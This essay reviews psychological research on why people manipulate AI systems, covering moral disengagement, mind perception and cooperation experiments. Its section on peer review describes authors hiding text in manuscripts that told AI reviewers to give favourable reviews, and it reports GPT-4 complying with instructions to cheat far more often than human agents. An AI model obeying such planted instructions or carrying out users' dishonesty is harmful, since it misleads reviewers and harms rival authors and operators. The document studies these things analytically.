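# Why people feel free to manipulate AI systems: moral disengagement, perceived mindlessness and what they mean for security

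## Manipulating an AI system, and two theories of why people feel free to do it

Manipulating an AI system means trying to make it act against its rules, or against the interests of whoever runs it, by deceiving or pressuring it. People do this to chatbots, shopping assistants and automated claims desks, often with less guilt than they would feel about manipulating a person. Psychologists and consumer researchers have proposed several explanations, which also matter for security because someone who expects to feel no guilt has one less reason to hold back.

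A passenger whose airline has lost a suitcase with £500 of contents might claim £800 from a chatbot that accepts figures up to £1,500 without proof, but hesitate to claim that much from a human clerk. In *No one is watching* (2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo presented nearly this case to 94 people in the UK. Some read that a human employee would process the claim, the others that an AI agent would, and all of them guessed how much the passenger, Sam, would ask for. The average guess was £726 with the human and £807 with the AI, so people expected Sam to overclaim in both cases, by about £81 more with the AI. This is a small result that only just clears the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants were also guessing at somebody else's behaviour, and because the airline had already let Sam down, a wish to get even may have influenced the amounts.

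### Kinds of manipulation and possible victims

Deceiving an AI system means giving it false information, as in the padded claim or when someone falsely tells a museum's ticket bot that they are a student. Jailbreaking means trying to get a model to produce something its developers built it to refuse, as when a pupil tries to get the finished answer from a homework tutor meant to give only hints. Coercing an AI system means putting pressure on it, for instance by threatening a hotel's booking assistant with a terrible review unless it waives a cancellation fee. The categories overlap because deception and coercion can be ways to jailbreak a model. None of these acts is wrong by definition, since a tester whom the developer pays to look for weaknesses does the same things with permission.

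Whether manipulation harms anyone, and whom, is a separate question. It might harm the AI itself, if an AI is something people can wrong. It can also harm the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system; here, the airline pays out £300 too much. Finally, it can harm third parties, who are outside the conversation, such as a restaurant owner whose rating drops after someone gets a chatbot to write fake reviews.

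A user can hold different beliefs about these three. Someone certain that a chatbot feels nothing can conclude that the chatbot isn't a victim, but the airline still loses money. People can easily confuse the two questions ("it's only a bot"), and much of what follows depends on keeping them separate. The earlier experiments that Espartel and colleagues review mostly involve shops, restaurants, hotels and insurance claims, where the loser is usually a business. They provide much less evidence about users whose requests could hurt a stranger. Those users may also have an excuse. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, a researcher remarks that delegating a task to an AI makes it easier to claim that one never meant the harm.

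### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

One theory tries to explain how people with ordinary morals can do cruel and dishonest things. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (2002) first describes how moral restraint works when it succeeds. People acquire standards of right and wrong as they grow up. They monitor their conduct and its circumstances, judge the conduct against those standards, and react to themselves with satisfaction or reproach. Bandura calls the reproach self-sanction, and it restrains people mostly before they act, because they expect it. The passenger at the clerk's desk notices that £800 would be a lie, expects to feel bad about it, and writes £500. Other researchers call this expected feeling anticipatory guilt.

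Bandura argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates the self-reaction, and that people have many ways to prevent this. He calls these ways moral disengagement. Someone who disengages keeps the same standards and would still say that lying is wrong, but doesn't apply them to the particular lie they are telling.

*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes eight mechanisms that act on the conduct, the actor's responsibility, the consequences or the victim.

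| Where it acts | Mechanism | What the person does | An ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Moral justification | Casts the act as serving a worthy purpose | A boy punches a classmate to defend a friend's good name |
| Conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a milder name | A manager who sacks someone calls it a "career alternative enhancement" |
| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | A driver slightly over the limit points to the ones who race |
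| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as somebody else's decision | A salesman misleads a buyer because the boss told him to |
| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group or a divided task | A committee votes through a cruel policy and no member feels answerable |
| Consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | A tenant leaves a flat filthy and never thinks about who cleans it |
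| Victim | Dehumanisation | Denies the victim human qualities | Football fans call the other side's supporters animals |
| Victim | Attribution of blame | Holds that the victim brought it on themselves | A shoplifter says the shop should have hired a guard |

Bandura thinks the most powerful mechanisms are those that change how people see the conduct itself. The others only remove guilt, but these can also let people take pride in an act by giving it a noble purpose. Disengagement also tends to happen gradually. People start with small wrongs that cause them some discomfort, and they commit larger ones as repetition reduces that discomfort.

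Experiments support parts of this. Bandura and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people behaved more aggressively when the experimenters gave the aggression a sanitised label, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident. But the researchers in those studies varied the conditions and observed behaviour; they assumed that participants were excusing their conduct and did not measure it. To measure the excuses, Bandura and colleagues wrote 32 statements excusing bad conduct, four for each mechanism, and gave them to 799 schoolchildren near Rome. Children who agreed more readily with the statements tended to anticipate less guilt and to be more aggressive and delinquent. The analysis found a single factor in the answers rather than eight, or even four, which suggests that the mechanisms are better read as a list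 of excuses than as eight separate habits of mind.

Milder wrongs show a similar pattern. In *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating*, Barbaranelli, Farnese and colleagues (2018) asked 223 Italian psychology students how far they accepted excuses for cheating, such as that asking for help in an exam "is just a request for solidarity". Students who accepted more of these excuses also admitted to more cheating, with a correlation of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match). It is hard to tell from this whether the excuses or the cheating came first. Barbaranelli and colleagues cite earlier work that followed students over time, in which excuses led to cheating and cheating then made the excuses come more easily.

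Dehumanisation is the entry in the table that is hard to apply to machines, because it means denying a victim qualities that the victim has. A user who thinks a chatbot has no feelings may simply be reporting how the chatbot seems to them, rather than denying something it has.

### Mind perception

A different line of research, on mind perception, studies how much mind people attribute to something, regardless of how much it has. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared every possible pair of characters on one question, such as which of the two is better able to feel pain.

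The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few dimensions underneath many ratings, and found two. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, choose and act, and covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Something can rate high on one dimension and low on the other. Respondents gave God, for example, a great deal of agency and very little experience.

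Agency and experience also relate to different moral judgments. When respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connect this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. Something that can plan and control itself can be at fault because it could have acted otherwise, while something that can suffer gives other people a reason not to make it suffer. Kurt Gray said in the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that beliefs about capital punishment, abortion and torture rest on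 how people perceive these two dimensions.

If that is right, people who see no experience in an AI system should feel free to mistreat it, however clever they think it is. From here on, "perceived mindlessness" means the belief that the system has no mind and, above all, no experience. This evidence is limited because the correlations compare only thirteen characters, and the question was about harming a character, not lying to it. A lie may not harm the one who is told it, and the passenger's £800 would not hurt the clerk either.

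Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had students rate at least forty entities, from a rock to Google to an elderly person. Across four studies, one dimension, from no mind to a full human mind, explained about 80 to 85% of the variation. They used few mental capacities, however, and acknowledge that using more might change the result. They describe work by Weisman and colleagues that used forty capacities and found three dimensions (body, emotion and cognition), a pattern that later held up less well outside the United States. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* also reports three factors in one experiment, with the extra one combining morality and understanding emotions. The one- and two-dimension accounts are closer than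 they sound, because in the 2007 data experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%. The capacities to feel and to plan rise together in most creatures, but a machine that plans without feeling would be an exception, and it seems worth distinguishing the two for that case.

### A different "mindlessness"

In the research literature, "mindlessness" can also describe the user rather than the machine. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". This usage goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer, who with Blank and Chanowitz (1978) called behaviour mindless when it looks considered but the person is not attending to its substance. According to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, researchers have not settled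 how much of people's social behaviour towards machines is this kind of reflex and how much is sincere belief that the machine has human traits.

If people carry their social habits over to machines without thinking, they should also carry over the habit of not lying to whoever is talking to them. Customers would then be somewhat less likely to lie to a claims chatbot that greets and thanks them as a clerk does, whatever they believe about its mind.

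The habit may be fading. In a 1994 experiment, students rated a computer that had tutored them. The ten who typed their ratings into that same computer gave it 5.6 on a ten-point index, and the ten who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both conditions. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, also finds no effect in adults under 30, but finds one in people aged 43 to 51. A plain desktop computer is very different from a chatbot, so these results don't rule out the same politeness towards today's AI systems. Heyselaar suggests that the effect belongs to new technology and wears off with familiarity, in which case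 politeness would offer little protection against manipulation in the long run.

### Four explanations

Bandura's theory needs a user who thinks the act is wrong, and mind perception concerns who can suffer a wrong. Neither quite covers the passenger who merely minds what the clerk will think. Espartel and colleagues call this perceived social judgment, the sense of being under evaluation by someone able to think badly of you, and they set it against guilt and moral disengagement as a rival explanation. A finding that people feel less guilt towards machines does not decide the matter, because a good excuse, a missing victim and an innocent act would all lower guilt. The explanations that the evidence has to separate are these:

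- Users know that what they are doing is wrong, and they excuse it, so that their own standards stop applying.
- Users see no victim, because they believe that an AI system has no experience and so cannot suffer a wrong.
- Users feel that nobody is judging them, because they do not think an AI system is able to form a bad opinion of them.
- Users think that they are doing nothing wrong in the first place, which leaves them with nothing to excuse.

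## The view that users excuse what they know to be wrong

Moral disengagement can explain why people manipulate AI systems only if those people have standards of honesty that apply to what they are doing. The passenger with the lost suitcase has to think it wrong to overclaim, even from a chatbot, and then find some reason why it is all right this time. If this happens often, we would expect people to give reasons for what they did, since someone who sees nothing wrong in an act has little need to explain it. We would also expect them to cheat more when the situation provides an excuse, and people who care a great deal about being honest to be harder to tempt than people who don't.

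### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented excuses come from academic publishing. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, unpaid and usually anonymously. Some of them have a chatbot do it, although many conferences forbid this. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts in a public repository contained text, hidden from human readers, that told language models to review the paper favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin repeated the search and found 18. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) notes that this is a minimum, because the search could not find prompts deleted before the papers were posted.

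The authors were trying to trick an AI system into giving a verdict that the reviewer using it had not asked for. Any harm would fall on people: the reviewer, the editors who rely on the review, and the other authors competing for places at the conference.

One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The professor argued that because conferences ban AI reviews, text that normally only an AI will read acts as a check on people who break the ban. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the insertion "inappropriate" and said the authors would withdraw their paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

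An anonymous author gave a fuller defence to the computer scientist Nil Mamano for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). One of the author's earlier papers had been rejected over what looked like an AI-written review. The reviewer didn't respond to follow-up questions, and the editors didn't bring in another reviewer. The author compared hiding the instruction to putting hot sauce in your own lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules". The author also called it "a small payback for what can be very detrimental to you".

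The institutions did not defend the practice. KAIST said it had not known about the instructions and does not tolerate them. The Stevens Institute of Technology told the Washington Post it was reviewing the matter, according to Wu (2025), *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*. Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University, who co-authored two of the papers, said a colleague had added the text without his knowledge. If that is true, he was saying who did it rather than displacing responsibility.

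### The eight mechanisms applied to AI

The defences fit several of Bandura's mechanisms. The Waseda professor uses moral justification by giving the instruction a worthy purpose, and the word "lazy" shifts some of the blame onto the reviewers. The hot sauce comparison attributes blame more directly, since the thief would not suffer if he left other people's lunches alone. Calling the instruction a small payback compares it with a larger wrong. The claim that "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules" leaves out the authors who hid nothing, whose papers now compete with one that an AI praised because it was instructed to.

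Two people supplied the four real justifications in the table below. The constructed ones illustrate how people might justify themselves using the remaining mechanisms, and are not evidence that anyone does.

| Mechanism | Justification for manipulating an AI system | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The hidden instruction is a check on reviewers who break the ban on AI | Waseda professor, in Nikkei Asia |
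| Euphemistic labelling | "I wasn't lying to the bot, I was seeing what it would accept" | Constructed |
| Advantageous comparison | The instruction is a "small payback" beside the damage a bad review can do | Anonymous author, in Blog of the APA |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The company put a bot in charge of refunds, and the bot said yes" | Constructed |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Everyone who applies for these jobs games the screening software" | Constructed |
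| Disregard or distortion of consequences | "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules" | Anonymous author, in Blog of the APA |
| Dehumanisation | "It's a program, so you can't really lie to it" | Constructed |
| Attribution of blame | A reviewer who falls for it is like a colleague who steals a doctored lunch | Anonymous author, in Blog of the APA |

None of the four real justifications depends on what an AI is or whether it can feel. The people who gave them were defending themselves against the charge that they had wronged other people.

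A justification can also be true, and calling a true one an excuse is misleading. Lin tests the claim that the instructions were traps by looking at their content. Someone who only wanted to expose AI use could have told the model to do something useless, such as reviewing a different paper, but the instructions in all 18 manuscripts were to praise or accept the paper, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral trap. Lin is more cautious about motives, because seven of the manuscripts contained the same sentence, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The anonymous author got the idea from a social media post. Someone who pastes in a line that colleagues are sharing may not have thought about it enough to need an excuse.

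### How the conferences ruled

ICML answered the "lazy reviewers" defence within days. Its *Publication Ethics* now classes a hidden instruction as scientific misconduct if the author intends it to win a favourable review, even where the rules forbid reviewers to use AI. The organisers compare it to bribery, because offering a reviewer a bribe is wrong even though the reviewer is not allowed to take it. They found such instructions in a handful of papers they had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, they judged rejection too severe and reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board.

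The rules for 2026 go further. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats the instruction as attempted collusion. If it works, both the author and the reviewer are accountable, because the author asked for a positive review and received one. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by an author whose paper contains such an instruction, "regardless whether all authors knew about it", so co-authors can no longer avoid the penalty by blaming whoever wrote it.

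ICML also showed that a trap can catch AI-written reviews without favouring anyone. Its organisers hid text in every 2026 submission that led most language models to include particular phrases in a review, and then looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found them in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement. The authors who complained about AI reviews therefore had a real grievance, and the method probably caught only careless offenders.

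Traps set in good faith can also do harm. NeurIPS, a third conference, hid similar text in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter in *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the text. He also objected that the practice treats reviewers as suspects.

These rulings show what the conferences consider wrong, but not what the authors believed when they hid the text. The KAIST professor's statement is the clearest sign that someone held a standard and set it aside. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician commenting from outside, similarly told Wu that authors know reviewers are breaking the rules, "and so then it's natural to want to cheat". But the anonymous author still sees nothing wrong with the instruction, which broke no explicit rule at the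 time, and says a harmless one would have been better partly because it might not have risked rejection. That is regret about a penalty, with little sign of the self-reproach that Bandura's theory requires.

### Servants and partners

In *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, Lei, Xie and Peng (2024) changed an AI agent's role to vary how easy unethical behaviour was to excuse, and tested whether behaviour changed too. In one field study and four scenario-based experiments, consumers dealt with either a "servant" agent or a "partner" agent. The roles differ in power, since a servant takes the customer's orders while a partner works alongside the customer. Consumers were more likely to behave unethically towards the servant.

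Lei and colleagues attribute this to anticipatory moral disengagement, meaning a readiness to excuse the misconduct before committing it. They base this on a mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause works through an intermediate variable. Here, the servant role has to raise people's readiness to make excuses, and that readiness has to predict the misconduct. Both the servant and the partner were AI systems, so a general belief that machines feel nothing would apply equally to both. That belief can't explain the difference in misconduct unless the partner role also made the agent seem to have more of a mind.

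The effect was weaker under three conditions:

- when the consumer had a strong moral identity, meaning that being a moral person was central to how they saw themselves
- when the AI agent was human-like
- when other people could easily see the consumer's behaviour.

The moral identity result best supports the excuse view. If consumers thought cheating a servant bot was acceptable, it is unclear why caring about morality would hold them back. The other two results fit rival explanations just as well, because customers may see a human-like agent as someone they could wrong, and other people can judge behaviour they see.

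The mediation result is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose which agent each person met but could not control how people excused their behavior. If the servant role also made consumers care less about the agent's opinion of them, and caring less made excuses easier to accept, moral disengagement would look like a cause even though it wasn't. Moral disengagement also failed as a mediator in at least one test that compared AI agents with humans.

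### Who makes excuses

If excuses matter, people who make them readily should misbehave more. In *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026) surveyed 491 English-speaking adults with an average age of 44. The survey measured unethical use of generative AI, agreement with eight general excuses for bad conduct, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a strategic readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and poor self-control).

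People who accepted more excuses reported more unethical use (a correlation of 0.42). Acceptance of excuses also correlated with Machiavellianism (0.53), psychopathy (0.51) and narcissism (0.43). Kırcaburun and Özdemir propose that people with antagonistic personalities make excuses more readily, which allows them to use AI unethically, and that this use leads to a compulsive, addiction-like reliance on AI. The estimated effect along the whole chain was tiny. For narcissism and Machiavellianism, a difference of one standard deviation in the trait went with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in compulsive use through this chain. For psychopathy, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the overall indirect effect was statistically significant.

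"Unethical use" in this survey mostly means passing off an AI's work as one's own, or using AI where it may not be appropriate. Such use deceives a teacher or an employer, while the AI system does exactly what its user asks. The results therefore apply to manipulating AI systems only by analogy.

Some of the 0.42 correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice, because one of the three parts of the unethical-use scale itself consists of excuses, such as the idea that using AI differs from traditional misconduct. This overlap doesn't explain all of it, since the correlation with the part about academic and professional honesty was still 0.39. Participants also described their own personality, excuses and misconduct in a single sitting. People who are frank about one fault may be frank about the others, while people who are good at excusing themselves may not report any misconduct.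 Most participants rejected the general excuses, with an average score of 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Criminologists proposed a version of this theory in 1957, when Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept conventional morality and suspend it when they break the law. They pointed out that delinquents often express guilt, admire honest people and distinguish between those they may victimise and those they must not. They called this suspension "neutralisation" and listed five techniques: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, claiming that the victim deserved it, accusing the accusers, and appealing to a higher loyalty such as friendship. Most of these have a close equivalent in Bandura's list.

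In 2010, Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance applied the theory to the workplace by asking employees about breaches of their employers' computer-security rules. Acceptance of such excuses predicted employees' intentions to break the rules better than the threat of punishment did. Breaking these rules resembles AI manipulation more closely than street crime does, because an employee who shares a password also breaks a rule that protects an organisation, usually without seeing anyone suffer. But the study measured intentions rather than actual breaches, and it found a correlation, which leaves the same doubts about cause as the AI survey.

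Volkan Topalli found that hardened street offenders felt no guilt to neutralise, because they considered their crimes acceptable and even attractive. Neutralisation theory therefore seems to apply only to people who are attached to ordinary rules, and some jailbreakers may not accept that any such rule covers what they do.

### Cheating through a machine

The most striking behavioural evidence concerns people who cheat through an AI system, not people who cheat one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which participants see the result of a die roll and report it, earning more for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report it for them and told the machine what to do in one of three ways. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* gives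 the proportion who stayed honest in each case:

| Who reported the roll | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report the number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Choose training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
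| A machine pursuing a goal | Choose a point on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The 95% figure supports the excuse view because it suggests that nearly everyone in these experiments had a working standard of honesty. That standard restrained people less when they could give vaguer instructions. Someone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has written down a lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and may never have to think of it as one. Between a third and a half of those who set goals cheated as much as they could, but many others cheated only partly, as one would expect from people who want the money and also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

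This looks like displacement of responsibility, but that is an inference, because the die-roll results show what people did, not how they excused it. A dial marked "maximize profit" might also suggest that the experimenters consider profit a legitimate goal, so participants who chose it may have felt they were following the rules.

It is less clear how much the machine itself contributed. When people wrote instructions in their own words for either a language model or a human agent, there was only some evidence that they intended more dishonesty with the AI. Much of the effect may come from delegating the task and being able to stay vague about it. The agents' behavior differed more than the instructions did. Asked to cheat outright in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. In a similar game about tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. An agent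 who refuses returns the decision to the person who made the request, and this was less likely to happen to people who delegated to GPT-4.

The closest equivalent in manipulating an AI is a customer who lies to a refund bot and then defends taking the money by saying that the bot approved it. The die-roll experiments make it plausible that people would use this excuse, but participants in them did not have to deceive a machine.

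### Whether anyone can dehumanise a machine

The concept of dehumanisation applies poorly to machines, because a person who says that a chatbot has no feelings may just be describing it. If people feel free to lie to chatbots mainly because they believe this, they are not suspending a moral standard, and "moral disengagement" is the wrong term.

A defender of the theory can reply that users are dehumanising the people behind the machine. A customer who talks of beating "the system" may be forgetting the employee who has to account for the missing money, and an author who thinks only about tricking an AI reviewer may be forgetting the rival who loses a place. On this reading, dehumanisation can still explain cases with human victims, but not cases where someone insults or deceives a chatbot and nobody else loses anything.

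A true statement can also work as an excuse. A shoplifter may be right that the shop is insured, yet mention it only when there is something worth stealing. Beliefs about AI could work the same way. To test this, researchers could ask people how much a chatbot feels, after telling only some of them that they will earn money by lying to it. If the prospect of money makes people rate the chatbot as less able to feel, the belief is at least partly an excuse. If their ratings stay the same, they see no victim. Lei and colleagues' finding that human-like agents weaken the effect is consistent with both explanations, because a human face would make it harder to deny a victim people already saw, but could also make them see one for the first time.

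The objection therefore seems right about dehumanisation of the machine itself, which belongs with the view that users see nobody to wrong. It doesn't apply to most of the other mechanisms, since a person can blame a reviewer or point to a worse offence without having a view on what an AI is.

### Whether the excuses come afterwards

The researchers who hid text in their manuscripts gave all their justifications afterwards. People who have to account for their conduct will look for reasons, whether or not those reasons influenced the decision. The criminologist Travis Hirschi raised this problem for neutralisation theory when he asked whether offenders develop their justifications before or after the offence. An excuse formed afterwards may protect someone's reputation or peace of mind, but it can't have caused what they did.

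The anonymous author's account gives the objection some support, because much of the moral reasoning seems to have come late. The author realised the instruction was a problem only when the conference rejected the paper for misconduct, and considered a less self-serving version only in hindsight. The co-authors had not known about the text beforehand, and accepted it after the rejection.

One reply is that an excuse invented after the first offence is available before the second. This fits Bandura's view that disengagement is gradual, and the studies of student cheating that Barbaranelli and colleagues cite, in which disengagement and cheating each influenced the other. Whether the excuse or the lie came first may not matter much for someone who lies to customer-service bots every month, but the objection still applies to someone who does it once.

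Lei and colleagues address the timing more directly by studying disengagement before the act. But people in a scenario experiment can report an intention and an excuse within minutes of each other, and may adjust one to match the other. Kırcaburun and Özdemir can't establish which comes first either, and acknowledge that compulsive AI use could erode moral standards instead of resulting from their absence.

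Köbis and colleagues changed how people gave instructions before anyone had a chance to cheat, and honesty fell, so excuses made up afterwards can't explain the result. But they didn't measure the excuse itself. A better test for manipulation would give some customers a ready-made excuse, for example by having a shop overcharge them slightly, and then let them claim a refund, which they could inflate, from either a bot or a human clerk. If the grievance increased false claims to the bot more than to the clerk, that would be good evidence that excuses help explain why people treat the two differently. If it increased both equally, excuses would still explain some of the lying, but not why people lie more to the bot.

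## The view that users see no one who could be wronged

Callers who want to complain to a phone company sometimes tell the automated menu that they want to buy something, because the sales line answers faster. Hardly anyone feels guilty about this lie or needs to justify it. The caller thinks that the menu can't be hurt and that the lie therefore has no victim.

People may believe that chatbots cannot suffer, and so feel no guilt about manipulating them. This explanation is simpler than moral disengagement because it doesn't require people to justify their behavior to themselves, and it applies to scrupulous people as much as to habitual liars.

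Someone who morally disengages sets aside a standard that covers the act. Someone who sees no victim has nothing to set aside, because their standard never covered it. The two should react differently to learning that a clerk has to make up the missing money. The person who saw no victim now has reason to see one, but a person whose excuse is that the company deserved it may not be disturbed.

### How much feeling people see in AI systems

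In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults about fourteen AI systems and twelve other things, including a rock, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each person saw a picture and short description of thirteen of the 26 and rated each from 0 to 100 on agency (planning and self-control), experience (physical or emotional pain and pleasure) and moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. For moral patiency, participants judged how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much moral concern it deserved.

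| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.0 (rock) | 21.9 (Jennie) | 39.4 (Cicero) | 93.7 |
| Experience | 3.6 (plate) | 4.9 (Roomba) | 16.9 (Jennie) | 96.9 |
| Moral patiency | 11.7 (rock) | 18.4 (Roomba) | 35.9 (Jennie) | 95.4 |

Participants' ratings of ChatGPT for experience did not differ significantly from their ratings of a rock. They rated Replika, a companionship chatbot, slightly higher, but thought that even Jennie, a robotic puppy, felt far less than an ant.

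So people credit AI systems with some ability to plan and almost none to feel. The AI systems rated as more able to feel also tended to be rated as more able to be wronged. Ten extra points of experience went with about four extra points of moral patiency, while ten extra points of agency went with only two. Lee, Lucas and Gratch found a similar link in people who had just dealt with artificial agents. After a negotiation, people granted moral standing only to agents they saw as able to feel, although perceived agency also mattered after simpler games about splitting money.

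People also consider things other than feeling. Participants gave the river high moral patiency even though they thought it felt almost nothing. They rated the corporation low on experience but moderate on moral patiency, which matters here because a padded claim usually harms a company. They even gave ChatGPT somewhat more moral patiency than the rock. Some may have been thinking of the owner, since wrecking a machine usually costs somebody money, but after a further analysis Ladak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings.

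### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Economic games provide the best evidence of how people behave when money is at stake, which ratings don't show. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who each played one of two games, with 604 Americans from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

In the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with none. The first player takes a risk by handing over the decision, but the second player faces no risk and only has to decide whether to leave a trusting partner with nothing for an extra 30 points (worth 60 cents in the American experiment).

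The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100.

Each participant played once, knowing whether the partner was another person or an AI agent. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Decision | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
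|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the Trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Either player in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American second players cooperated with AI agents less than half as often as with humans. The ten-point gap in Japan was not statistically significant.

Distrust of machines does not explain why American second players defected against AI agents, because they already knew that the first player had cooperated. Before seeing that move, 83% of them predicted that an AI partner would cooperate, and 79% predicted that a human partner would. American first players, who could lose if their partner defected, trusted AI agents about as often as they trusted people.

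The earlier American paper, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), tested other explanations, including that people just enjoy beating a machine. The test of that explanation used Stag Hunt, a game in which abandoning a cooperative partner leaves a player ahead of the partner but poorer than if both had cooperated. Cooperation was 80% with AI agents and 86% with humans, which was not a significant difference, so the wish to win can't be the main reason for the gaps elsewhere. In another game, the partner took a risk that could benefit only the participant. Participants returned the kindness 43% of the time when the partner was human and 22% when it was an AI agent.

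The "AI" in these experiments was a very simple program that, in each role, cooperated with the same probability as the human players had. A difference in how the partners behaved therefore can't explain why people treated them differently. But the program had no voice or name and held no conversation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a chatbot. The Japanese data date from June to August 2021 and the American data are older, so both predate the release of ChatGPT. Years of talking to chatbots may have changed how people respond, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

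Nobody received the AI agent's points either, so an American who took 100 points and left the agent with none was right to think that no one would lose out. The Trust game therefore shows how people behave when there is no victim, whereas an airline that pays a passenger £300 too much loses money. The 2021 experiments partly addressed this difference by telling some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and those participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But an unnamed institution may be too remote for participants to care much about. Karpus and colleagues cite other research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its payoff determined another person's earnings.

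Even the American results may not be about suffering. Karpus and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people return cooperation because they recognise that the other person has given something up. A machine that cooperates may seem only to be following its program, and so to have given up nothing. Someone who thinks this way might exploit a machine even if they believed it could feel, because they are judging whether it can choose.

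### Guilt after exploiting a machine

After the games, players rated six emotions, including guilt, from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative human gave guilt an average rating of 1.5, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI agent. The spread of the answers implies that most of those who exploited an AI agent reported no guilt at all. Japanese players reported about the same guilt whether they had exploited a human or an AI agent. Their average for exploiting an AI agent was 2.5, higher than the Americans' average for exploiting a human.

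These averages leave out anyone who would have felt too guilty to exploit their partner. Only a quarter of American second players exploited a human, while two thirds exploited an AI agent, so the average for human partners probably leaves out more guilt-prone people. If so, the true difference in guilt is larger than the gap between 1.5 and 0.7. For the same reason, the averages probably understate how much worse Japanese players felt than Americans about exploiting an AI agent, because fewer Japanese players did so.

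Karpus and colleagues offer an explanation that fits perceived mindlessness well, citing a study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. But they call the explanation speculation, and they did not ask their own players how much they thought the AI agent could feel. They also suggest that Japanese players may care about their reputation even in front of a machine, or may be quicker to imagine a person who gains or loses from what the machine earns. If reputation is the reason, perceived social judgment explains the result better than perceived mind does.
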